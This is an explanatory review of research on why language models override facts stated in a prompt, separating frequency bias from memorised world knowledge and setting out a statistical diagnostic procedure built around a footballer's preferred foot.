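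Models fine-tuned on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for those fine-tuned on obscure ones. Both fine-tuning sets used the same three answers, so how often each answer appeared in them can't explain the gap. The models trained on obscure subjects also paid less attention to the name, as the theory predicts. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the extra errors were "actor" or another generic answer, but *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports that part of the theory, reporting that models answer unfamiliar questions according to the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples they were fine-tuned on.

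A common value can therefore come from a small fine-tuning set as well as from the web. None of these tests put a contradicting fact in the prompt. If the same mechanism applies when the prompt does contain one, fine-tuning on obscure facts should make a model less likely to override the prompt with what it learned about Messi, and more likely to override it with the common value "right".

### What if truth and falsehood are equally frequent?

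A model that only reproduced frequencies would not prefer a true answer to a false one it had read equally often. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

Researchers usually check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution, but this can mislead. If a model gives the correct solution 50% and ten wrong ones 5% each, the correct one has the higher probability in every comparison, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could produce. A model that reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure.

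When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, while smaller models gave correct and incorrect solutions about equal probability. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions 48.8%, also about half. In further tests with up to 3.08 billion parameters, correct solutions got about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against the consistent rule. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where correct solutions got 55.6%.

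So these models learned more than how often each solution appeared, but they learned which solutions followed a consistent rule, not which were correct. The correct method helps a model predict the text of every problem, and a consistent false rule helps about as much, but a random error helps with only one.

Facts about people and places have less regularity for a model to exploit, since no rule determines which foot a player prefers. In the closest test, Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. In the maths problems, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions contained consistent errors, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

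The "knowledge" in world-knowledge bias therefore doesn't have to be true. If most of a model's training text called Messi right-footed, the model would probably learn to associate him with "right", and that association could override a correct "left" in the prompt.

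## Which experiments have separated the two influences?

Replacing a name with a placeholder, as in the "Player 17" example, should weaken world-knowledge bias but not frequency bias. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on three models in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, which is still the clearest early separation of the two influences. However, their models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, not report a stated attribute.

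### Two shortcuts for judging what follows

In this task, the model reads a premise and decides whether it entails a conclusion, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premise is. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". The main test set, Levy/Holt, had 1,784 sentence pairs, half of them true entailments. Both sentences in a pair contain the same two names, so the answer depends only on the phrases that link them. McKenna and colleagues chose pairs in which entailment can hold in only one direction. Defeating a team entails having played it, for example, but the reverse is not true.

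*Attestation bias* is a model's tendency to answer "entails" because it already treats the conclusion as true. A model with this bias answers "entails" for the conclusion "Google owns YouTube" regardless of the premise. McKenna and colleagues tested which conclusions each model treated as true by separately prompting it to label each one true, false or unknown.

*Relative frequency bias* is the tendency to answer "entails" when the premise's wording is rarer than the conclusion's. A model with this bias will correctly infer "whiskey contains alcohol" from "whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol", and correctly reject the reverse, because "consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains". The shortcut often works because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones ("sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints is running). But it fails when the premise is rarer than the conclusion and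 unrelated to it.

### Random premises and new names

McKenna and colleagues tested for attestation bias by keeping each conclusion and replacing its premise with a random one about the same two names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. "Entails" was therefore the wrong answer for nearly every new pair, though a manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises happened to entail the conclusion.

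Models were more likely to wrongly answer "entails" when they already treated the conclusion as true. Meta's LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to do so, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 2.2 times and Google's PaLM-540B 2.0 times. GPT-3.5 gave this wrong answer 41.3% of the time for conclusions it treated as true and 18.8% for the others. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered these rates to 39.0% and 17.6%. LLaMA and PaLM had no instruction tuning, so the bias must already arise in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

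McKenna and colleagues then went back to the original premises and changed the names. This leaves the logic intact, so a model that relied only on the wording would recognise as many true entailments as before:

| Names | Example premise | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | Location X exports tons of food Y | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
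| Rare real names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Frequent real names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

All three models recognised fewer entailments with new names, and frequent names reduced recognition more than rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as "indices" to what they have memorised. For example, a model has memorised a lot about Helsinki, but nothing about it exporting apples, so it is less likely to accept the conclusion. This fits the experiments on capitals, where frequent countries influenced the answers more than rare ones.

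PaLM's result with placeholders doesn't fit as well. "Location X" should bring up even less from training than a rare name, yet PaLM did worse with it. Text containing placeholders may be unusual enough to cause errors by itself.

### Why placeholders separate memory from word frequency

McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in the random-premise test with placeholders such as "location X". A model can't have memorized facts about a placeholder, but the other words, such as "exports", are as common as before. With placeholders, GPT-3.5 labelled only two of the conclusions true, while LLaMA and PaLM labelled 6.2% and 3.9% of them true. Wrong "entails" answers became less common overall, but they were still 1.6 times as likely for LLaMA, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM when the premise's wording was rarer than the conclusion's, compared with when it was more common. This difference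 was smaller with real names.

McKenna and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on the wording when they have no memory to use. But the ratios could be larger without any such change. Suppose that wording alone produces wrong answers 20% of the time when it favours "entails" and 10% when it doesn't, and that memory adds 15 percentage points to both. The ratio is then 1.4 with names (35 to 25) and 2 without them (20 to 10), even though the wording adds 10 points in both cases.

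A second comparison is more informative. McKenna and colleagues scored the models on pairs where a bias points to the right answer and on pairs where it points to the wrong one, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table shows how many points each model lost between the first group and the second:

| Model | Attestation, real names | Attestation, placeholders | Relative frequency, real names | Relative frequency, placeholders |
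|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 57.4 | 17.7 | 9.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.2 | 48.3 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| PaLM-540B | 47.6 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 12.6 |

Placeholders reduced the loss from attestation bias and increased the loss from relative frequency bias in all three models. These opposite effects suggest that the two biases are distinct.

GPT-3.5 still lost 48.3 points with placeholders, even though they left it almost no relevant memory to draw on. The pairs that conflict with its memory may therefore be harder for some other reason too, so the change in the loss is a better measure of memory's influence than the loss itself. The pattern was less regular on RTE-1, an older test set with more varied sentences. There, placeholders increased LLaMA's loss due to attestation bias from 24.7 to 28.8 points and reduced GPT-3.5's loss due to relative frequency bias from 34.2 to 30.5.

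These are old models, and LLaMA and PaLM performed close to chance without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 showed the same two weaknesses in a smaller check. McKenna and colleagues also couldn't search the models' training data for word frequencies, so as a stand-in they used Google's n-gram counts, which record how often phrases appear in books, for 1950 to 2019.

A more important limit for the question of preferred foot is that the experiment measured how common the phrases linking two names are, not how common the values of an attribute are. Applied to footballers, this would compare the frequency of "prefers" and "favours", not "right" and "left". The random premises also neither supported nor contradicted the conclusion, so *s*, the push of the prompt in the footballer example, was close to zero. The experiment shows that memory and word frequency can each mislead a model, and that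 one can weaken while the other doesn't, but it doesn't show that either is strong enough to override a plain statement.

### Reducing one bias can leave the other in place

Attestation bias has persisted in later models. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-premise test on Llama 3, Mistral and a small DeepSeek reasoning model. They found gaps of 19 to 33 percentage points between conclusions the models classified as true and other conclusions. The gaps were smaller when the models reasoned step by step. Fine-tuning on counterfactual inferences, which are logically valid but need not be true, reduced the gaps to between 6 and 13 points. In such examples, whether the model classifies a conclusion as true is little help in deciding whether it follows from the premise.

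Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) reported in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* that the same kind of fine-tuning strengthened relative frequency bias. In the counterfactual training set, the verbs in the conclusions of true entailments were nearly six times as common as those in the premises, so the models could learn the shortcut from it. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 74.0 to 85.2 on test pairs that fit the frequency pattern, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on pairs that went against it. Two other small models had similar results.

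Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off with a method that needs no fine-tuning. They had a model rewrite the premise into several versions it already treated as true, then combined its answers. This reduced attestation bias but increased relative frequency bias. Without the method, their models showed severe attestation bias but no relative frequency bias, and even did better on the pairs where frequency favored the wrong answer. Relative frequency bias thus seems to depend more than attestation bias on how researchers put the question.

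### Knowing both numbers and choosing the wrong one

Memory and frequency can also conflict when the prompt states no fact. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The lengths the models gave ranked the pairs correctly more often than their direct answers did. A model could therefore give lengths that ranked two rivers correctly and still answer that the shorter one was longer.

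The questions covered ten attributes, including the height of mountains, the population of cities and the hotness of peppers. Finding the cause of the errors was difficult because the possible shortcuts overlap. Mount Everest is the tallest mountain, but it is also one of the most famous, and its name often appears near the word "tallest". Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected pairs so that four features varied independently:

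- whether the larger item was also the more popular one, based on page views
- whether the prompt mentioned the larger item first
- whether the larger item's name was more closely associated with words such as "longest"
- whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order

The order of the two names was the strongest shortcut in every model. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one, and about 1.05 to 1.15 times as likely when word associations favored it. Having the right numbers helped larger models more, making the largest ones about 1.5 times as likely to answer correctly.

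For the smallest models, a simple formula based on name order, popularity and word associations predicted their choices better than their own numerical estimates did. The largest models relied on their estimates mainly when these were accurate and the two values were far apart. Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but didn't remove the inconsistency. In many of the written explanations that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose first and produce supporting numbers afterwards.

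The popularity effect looks more like a learned association between fame and size than a simple preference for famous names. Half of the prompts asked for the smaller item, so a preference for famous names would have helped on one half and hurt on the other, and its effects should largely have cancelled out. The association between fame and size is often accurate, since famous cities tend to have more people.

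Models can also prefer famous names when the question has nothing to do with size. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on four multiple-choice datasets and found that they often chose a well-known wrong option over a less-known right one. Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they asked models about pairs of similar scientists. The effect of fame evidently depends on the question and on how similar the options are.

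### Watching the shortcuts appear during training

Page views are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with counts from the public training data of OLMo-2. France appears in that data 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil's area is about 15 times as large. A model that picks the more frequent name when asked which country is larger will therefore be wrong.

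Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch and tested them repeatedly during training. At each test, they counted how often the model had seen each name and checked how well those counts, the position of the names in the prompt and the true values predicted its choices. The models first favoured the more frequent name, then the name in a particular position, and finally the correct answer.

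Models this small couldn't learn the task from ordinary text, so Chan and colleagues added sentences that compared countries correctly. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the training data or less, the models never progressed beyond favouring a position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went directly from relying on frequency to answering correctly.

Chan and colleagues tested whether uneven frequencies cause the first phase by selecting text in which every country appeared about equally often. The preference for frequent names became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the added comparisons were evenly distributed too. The models also learned the correct answers sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but selecting different documents also changes what the text is about. For instance, reducing mentions of the United States removes a lot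 of text about American politics.

The same order appeared in full-sized OLMo-2 models trained only on natural text, although some models and tasks skipped a phase. In the earliest public version of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 task variants. These included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. This early bias seems to be a preference for the frequent name itself, unlike the association between fame and size in Lehmann and colleagues' finished models.

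The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries' areas. The 13-billion-parameter model started to do so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. In the small models trained from scratch, some frequency bias remained late in training. This resembles Zucchet and colleagues' finding that models learn which values are common before they learn which person each value belongs to.

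Comparing two countries still differs from reporting a footballer's preferred foot in two ways. First, the countries are both the subjects of the question and the possible answers, so subject frequency and value frequency are the same count, whereas "Messi" and "left" have separate counts. Second, the model is supposed to compare the countries from memory, so the frequency shortcut overrides facts learned in training rather than facts stated in the prompt.

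### Recall, shortcut or guess?

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model remembered a fact. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may know where the author was born, or it may be going by her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a procedure for telling these cases apart and applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. It asks three questions:

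1. Is the model completing a fact? If it continues with ordinary text instead of, say, a place name, the case counts as generic language modelling.
2. Is the answer stable? It has to be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. Otherwise, it counts as guesswork.
3. Could a shortcut explain the answer? The possible shortcuts are an overlap between the words of the subject and the answer, the origin that a person's name suggests, and a question wording that favours one answer.

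To get clear examples of shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues used invented people, about whom the models couldn't have learned any facts. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it was correct and stable, showed no detected shortcut, and was about a subject popular enough for the model to have probably learned the fact. The other categories include wrong answers.

The shortcuts include frequency bias, but also guesses based on a person's name, which fall between the two influences. A model shows frequency bias if it answers that the invented Adam Doe was born in London because "London" often follows "was born in". If it answers that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea, the answer depends on the name but isn't a remembered fact about a person. A test that only checks whether changing the name changes the answer would count the second case as world knowledge.

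Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that earlier studies had treated as recalled facts. They found that the model had probably relied on a shortcut for 510 of them, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. Geva and colleagues drew on the same collection for their three-step account of recall, so their averages may mix recall with educated guesses.

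The procedure can't estimate how often models use shortcuts in general. Its GPT-2 XL set has 8,352 examples of shortcuts and 1,322 of exact recall, but those numbers depend on how Saynova and colleagues built the set. Detecting a possible shortcut also doesn't prove that the model used it, and the procedure missed some shortcuts.

None of the prompts in this procedure contradicts what the model remembers. The experiments on capitals by Fouilhé and colleagues come closer, but they provide little evidence about frequency bias because no capital is a common value in the way that "right" is for footballers. Separating the two influences for a stated attribute requires a four-cell test, with known and invented entities that each have common and uncommon stated values.

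## How can a particular failure be diagnosed?

Suppose a football club's AI assistant reads a table that lists a player as left-footed, then reports that he is right-footed. A developer can't tell the cause from this answer alone, because a misread row, frequency bias and memory would all produce the same error. To find the cause, the developer must change one part of the prompt at a time and measure how often the error recurs.

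### Six checks in order

The order matters, because the early checks catch problems that would make the later results meaningless.

1. Ask the model to quote the player's row, ideally in the same prompt as the original question. If it can't, the problem is reading or retrieval. The question should also specify that the answer must come from the table.
2. Delete the row and ask again, perhaps 20 times. This is the no-context baseline. If the model mostly answers "left", its memory agrees with the table and can't explain the error.
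3. Put the row back, but give the player an invented name. His club, birth date and shirt number may identify him too, so they also need to change. If the error disappears, memory probably caused it. If it persists, frequency bias or plain difficulty is more likely.
4. Change the stated value to "right", for the real player and for the invented one. A careless model makes mistakes in both directions, while frequency bias mostly turns "left" into "right".
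5. Sort the wrong answers into the remembered value, the common value and everything else. Keep refusals and hedged answers separate.
6. Repeat all of this in several wordings, because a change of wording alone can take a model from almost no overrides to almost nothing else.

Sorting the answers requires knowing the common value, which a developer can get from the model itself. Saynova and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with "He", "She" or "It" and looked at the model's ten most probable next words. For example, GPT-2 XL gave "Canada" as the citizenship of Balo Windhair, an invented person, and this test identified "Canada" as an answer that the wording favours whoever the subject is. For preferred foot, a developer could find the common value without access to the training data by asking about "he" or averaging over many invented names.

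### A four-cell example

Prompts about a single player give too few answers to estimate rates reliably, so the next step is to build a few hundred similar prompts. Varying both the player and the stated value produces four groups. The percentages below, invented for illustration, show how often a model contradicts the table in each group of 400 prompts.

| | Common value stated ("right") | Rare value stated ("left") | Added by the rare value |
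|---|---|---|---|
| Invented player | 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| Known player, memory disagrees with the table | 12% | 25% | 13 points |
| Added by memory | 11 points | 16 points | 5 points |

The model has no memory of the invented players, so the 8 points in the top row come from frequency bias alone. Memory adds 11 points when the table gives the common value, as in Messi's case, and 16 points when it gives the rare one. If the two effects added up, the rate for known players with the rare value would be 1 + 8 + 11 = 20%. The actual rate is 25%, and the extra 5 points are the interaction between the two effects.

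It would be tempting to conclude that the two biases reinforce each other, but that depends on the scale. The rare value multiplies the odds of an error by almost 10 for invented players (from 1/99 to 9/91) and by only about 2.4 for known ones (from 12/88 to 25/75). On the log-odds scale the interaction is therefore negative, at −1.39. Had the influences added up in log-odds, the last rate would have been about 57%. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many errors a fix could prevent, while log-odds are closer to how a model weighs two answers. (Even then, each rate mixes easy and hard prompts, so it isn't a direct test of how the influences combine within one answer.)

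Preferred foot has another drawback here. A prompt contradicts the model's memory only if it says "right" for a known left-footed player or "left" for a known right-footed one. The 12% and the 25% therefore come from different players, who may not be equally famous. In the 25% group, "right" is both the remembered value and the common one, so sorting the errors can't separate the effect of memory from that of the common value.

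An attribute with more possible values, such as a musician's instrument, avoids both problems. A prompt about a well-known trumpeter can contradict the model's memory with either a common instrument, such as "guitar", or a rare one, such as "harp". If the prompt says "harp" and the model answers "trumpet", it has probably used memory. If it answers "guitar", frequency bias is the better explanation.

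### How certain are these numbers?

The standard error of a rate *p* from *n* independent prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a difference between two independent rates, the quantities under the root add up, and for the interaction all four do. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% range. For the effect of frequency among invented players, this is

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/400 + 0.09 × 0.91/400) = 0.030

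or 3 points either way.

This simple range is unreliable for small samples and for rates near zero. With 20 prompts and no errors, it would run from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian ranges or the Wilson interval, which is

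(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With no errors in 20 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. The table uses Wilson intervals for the four rates and the simple formula for the differences.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Invented player, common value | 1% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| Invented player, rare value | 9% | 6.6% to 12.2% |
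| Known player, common value | 12% | 9.2% to 15.6% |
| Known player, rare value | 25% | 21.0% to 29.5% |
| Frequency bias alone | 8 points | 5.0 to 11.0 |
| Memory, common value stated | 11 points | 7.7 to 14.3 |
| Memory, rare value stated | 16 points | 10.9 to 21.1 |
| Interaction | 5 points | −1.1 to 11.1 |

The data would be enough to show that both biases exist, but not that they interact. The test would need about 1,200 prompts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points.

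These ranges assume 400 independent prompts. If the prompts cover only 100 players in four wordings each, and the model gives the same answer about a player in all four wordings, there are only 100 independent observations and every range should be about twice as wide. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same item.

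One remedy is to resample whole players instead of single prompts, as Tighidet and colleagues did with whole documents, though Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives ranges that are too narrow in small tests. If each invented player is tested with both stated values, a developer can compute the difference for each player, which usually narrows the range because features of the name affect both answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered comparisons.

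### Sorting errors about pictures

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a recent test on images, shows how much the sorting step can reveal. The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows something familiar, and the other shows the same thing with an unusual number of parts, such as a parrot with four legs. They asked 16 models to count the parts.

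The models answered correctly for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models just count badly. But on altered pictures, 39.1% of all answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so 77% of the wrong answers were the usual number.

If the models had picked among the wrong options at random, that figure would be about a third, because the questions were multiple-choice and the usual number was always one of the three wrong options. When the models had to write the number themselves, the usual number still made up about 74% of errors.

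Some of these answers may also be ordinary miscounts that happened to give the usual number, as when a model counts one tail on a dog with two. If miscounts are as likely to move away from the usual number as towards it, they could explain at most about 11 of the 39 points. Models also gave the usual number more often when parts had been removed from the picture (64% to 67%) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%), apparently because an extra leg is easier to notice than a missing one.

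When Alzahrani and colleagues changed "parrot" to "animal" in the question, accuracy barely changed, presumably because the picture still showed a parrot, so this test did not help find the cause. They then kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the share of usual answers by 4.8 points. Recognising the subject therefore seems to contribute to the errors, although a sharp leg or feather can still reveal the subject. Telling the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what was visible also raised accuracy by just 4.3 points, so confusion about the task can't explain most of the errors.

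Even this sorting doesn't show which bias caused a failure, because a usual number can be both remembered and common. A model has learned that dogs have four legs, but four is also a common number of legs for animals in general. Subjects that differ from their wider group are more informative. On altered pictures of crawling creatures such as flies and spiders, models gave the usual number 73% of the time and the correct one 20%, which leaves only about 7% for all other answers. If the models had been falling back on a number common to all animals, we would expect more answers of two or four. This looks more like knowledge of the particular creature, unless the reference class is insects, for which six legs is the common value.

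### Persuasion and susceptibility

Sorting uses only the model's final answer, which may stay the same while the probabilities behind it shift a great deal. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du and colleagues define two scores that use the probabilities. The persuasion score ψ measures how far one context *c*, such as "Messi is right-footed", moves the answers *a* to a question *q*:

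ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*)]

Here p(*a* | *q*) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if the context leaves that average unchanged. The susceptibility score χ is the mean persuasion score for a question, with each context weighted by its probability:

χ(*q*) = Σ_c p(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*)

In information theory this quantity is the mutual information between the context and the answer.

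Suppose that there are two equally likely contexts, one stating "left" and one stating "right". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores might be:

| Player | P(left) when the prompt states "left" | P(left) when it states "right" | Persuasion of "left" | Persuasion of "right" | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messi | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| An invented player | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

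For Messi, the average probability of "left" is 0.795. The persuasion of "right" is therefore 0.60 × log(0.60/0.795) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.205), or about 0.10. A model that always followed the prompt would have a susceptibility of log 2, about 0.69.

Both players score 0.14, well below that maximum, but for different reasons. Memory makes the model less likely to answer "right" for Messi, and frequency bias makes it less likely to answer "left" for the invented player. Susceptibility measures the size of this effect but not which answer is affected, so the score alone doesn't show the cause.

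For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, Du and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.23 between susceptibility and how often an entity and its answer appear within 50 words of each other in the training data. The model thus tended to be less susceptible about familiar facts, but this correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The clearest pattern was that the highest scores fell as co-occurrence rose, while pairs that rarely appeared together had both high and low scores. Real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question.

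The choice of contexts probably weakened the link. Each entity appeared in only 6 of the 600 contexts for its kind of question, and the average weighted all 600 equally. The score for Slovenia's capital therefore depended mostly on statements about other places and did not directly measure whether a model accepts a stated fact about Slovenia.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a *targeted persuasion score*, which also shows whether the context moves the model toward or away from a chosen answer. Its simplest version is the probability of that answer with the context minus its probability without any. If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.05 for Messi with no context and 0.40 after reading that he is right-footed, the score for "right" is 0.35. For the trumpeter, a developer could compute the score for each of "harp", "trumpet" and "guitar"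 to see which answers the context made more or less likely.

Persuasion scores from different papers may not be comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues say the original score is measured against the answer given without context. By that definition, the persuasion score of "right" for Messi would be 0.56 instead of 0.10.

### Where a diagnosis can go wrong

Popularity is a poor substitute for training counts when the entities being compared are all obscure or all famous. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 entities in OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views. The average rank correlation was 0.76 overall, but 0.41 among popular entities and 0.10 among rare ones. The sample contained only the most and least frequent entities of each type,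 so much of the 0.76 comes from the gap between the two groups.

Other estimates vary just as much. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between popularity and counts in the Pile for 525 concepts, while *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds 0.35 between page views and frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text. Counting an entity's links in Wikidata seems no better, since *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.26 between those links and training counts. It is reasonable to use page views to divide players into famous and obscure, but not to rank players within either group.

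General word lists are worse for measuring how common a value is, because they count a word in all its senses. "Right" is very common, but mostly because of phrases like "right now" and "the right answer", which have nothing to do with feet.

A rare stated value also has to be plausible, or the model may reject it for good reasons. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for their altered documents to prevent this. Dates had to stay in order, parts had to add up to their totals, and new numbers had to be close to the old ones, which ruled out values such as a lifespan of 800 years. An AI agent drafted the questions and annotations, but people had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs, and the work took about 200 hours for 100 documents.

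Invented names can contain hints. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL associated the invented names Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and Adolphe Trudeau with Quebec. The model also gave 1,771 answers about invented subjects that were consistent across different wordings, even though no filter had detected a shortcut.

Asking a language model to invent the names creates a different problem, because models often repeat names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that stories from 20 models used a few names, such as Elara and Elias, disproportionately often. Without countermeasures, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When the most common names were banned, the models overused others instead. In *FAME* (2025), which needed fictional actors, only 42%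 to 82% of freely generated names were unique, depending on the language. A test with 100 "invented" players may therefore contain far fewer distinct names, including some the model has already seen in other AI-written text. It is safer to combine first names and surnames from long lists and then search the web for each result to check that no such player exists.

Answers of several tokens complicate any score based on probabilities. "South Korea" and "South Africa" start with the same word, so the probability of the first token can't distinguish them. Du and colleagues used only the next token because sampling full answers took too much computation, and they list this as a limitation. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) also criticizes this approach and samples whole answers instead. If the possible answers are known in advance, a developer can multiply the token probabilities within each one. If "South"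 has a probability of 0.6 and "Korea" then has 0.9, "South Korea" gets 0.54. Variants such as "left" and "left-footed" should count as one answer.

Finally, the model may not have learned every famous player's preferred foot. Suppose it had learned this for only 60% of the "known" players in the four-cell example and treated the rest like invented ones. The 11 points that memory added when the table's entry was "right" would then come entirely from that 60%, so the effect on those players would be 11/0.6, or about 18 points.

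The no-context baseline should remove players the model doesn't know, but it does so unevenly when one value of an attribute is much more common than the others. A model that answers "right" for everyone passes the baseline for every right-footed player and fails it for every left-footed one. Unknown right-footed players are therefore more likely to remain in the test, which makes memory look weaker than it is. For right-footed players, it helps to compare the model's confidence in "right" with its confidence in that answer for invented names, and to keep only those for whom it is clearly higher.

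## Do the two influences arise in different parts of the model?

The checks described so far change the prompt and compare the answers, but with an open model, researchers can also change the model while it runs and look for parts that contribute to one influence but not the other. They have found some parts that affect the choice between memory and the prompt, and others that shift answers towards generally common words. These findings come from different models and tasks, so they don't yet show that frequency bias and world-knowledge bias have separate sources.

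### A head that recalls capitals

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads. Each head adds its output to a token's representation, so researchers can work out how much that head raises or lowers the score of each possible next word.

Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, using 200 of their prompts about capitals. The model had answered half of them with the stated city ("London") and half with the remembered one ("Warsaw"). For each head, they subtracted its score for one city from its score for the other. The difference is roughly the head's contribution to the log-odds. They called the heads that consistently favoured the remembered city "memory heads".

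They then multiplied the output of one memory head, in layer 15, by different numbers. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's effect, and a negative number reverses it. With a multiplier of −0.7, the share of answers giving the stated city rose from 26% to 86.2% across the full set of prompts (the paper's abstract gives 88%). The share giving the remembered city fell from 43% to 4%.

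Reversing the head also changed the wording of the answers. Before the intervention, 31% of answers named neither the right capital nor the city stated in the prompt, and most of those just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The share of all answers that began with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 13% to 91% after the intervention, and 92% of those later answers gave the stated city. So reversing the head may have worked partly by making the model repeat the false sentence, and not only by blocking its memory of the right capital.

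Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Turning the same head up raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also reports that copying is easier to induce than recall. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in the feed-forward sublayers, which scaling a head doesn't change. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists the same gap as a limitation of its own experiments on heads.

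The head also seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general. The words it promotes most strongly include "Italy", "Naples", "Greece" and "Athens". When Yu and colleagues scaled it in the same way on a dataset covering many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer answers from memory, but also fewer from the prompt and more that matched neither. The head is not the only one of its kind, since reversing another in layer 11 had a similar effect on capitals.

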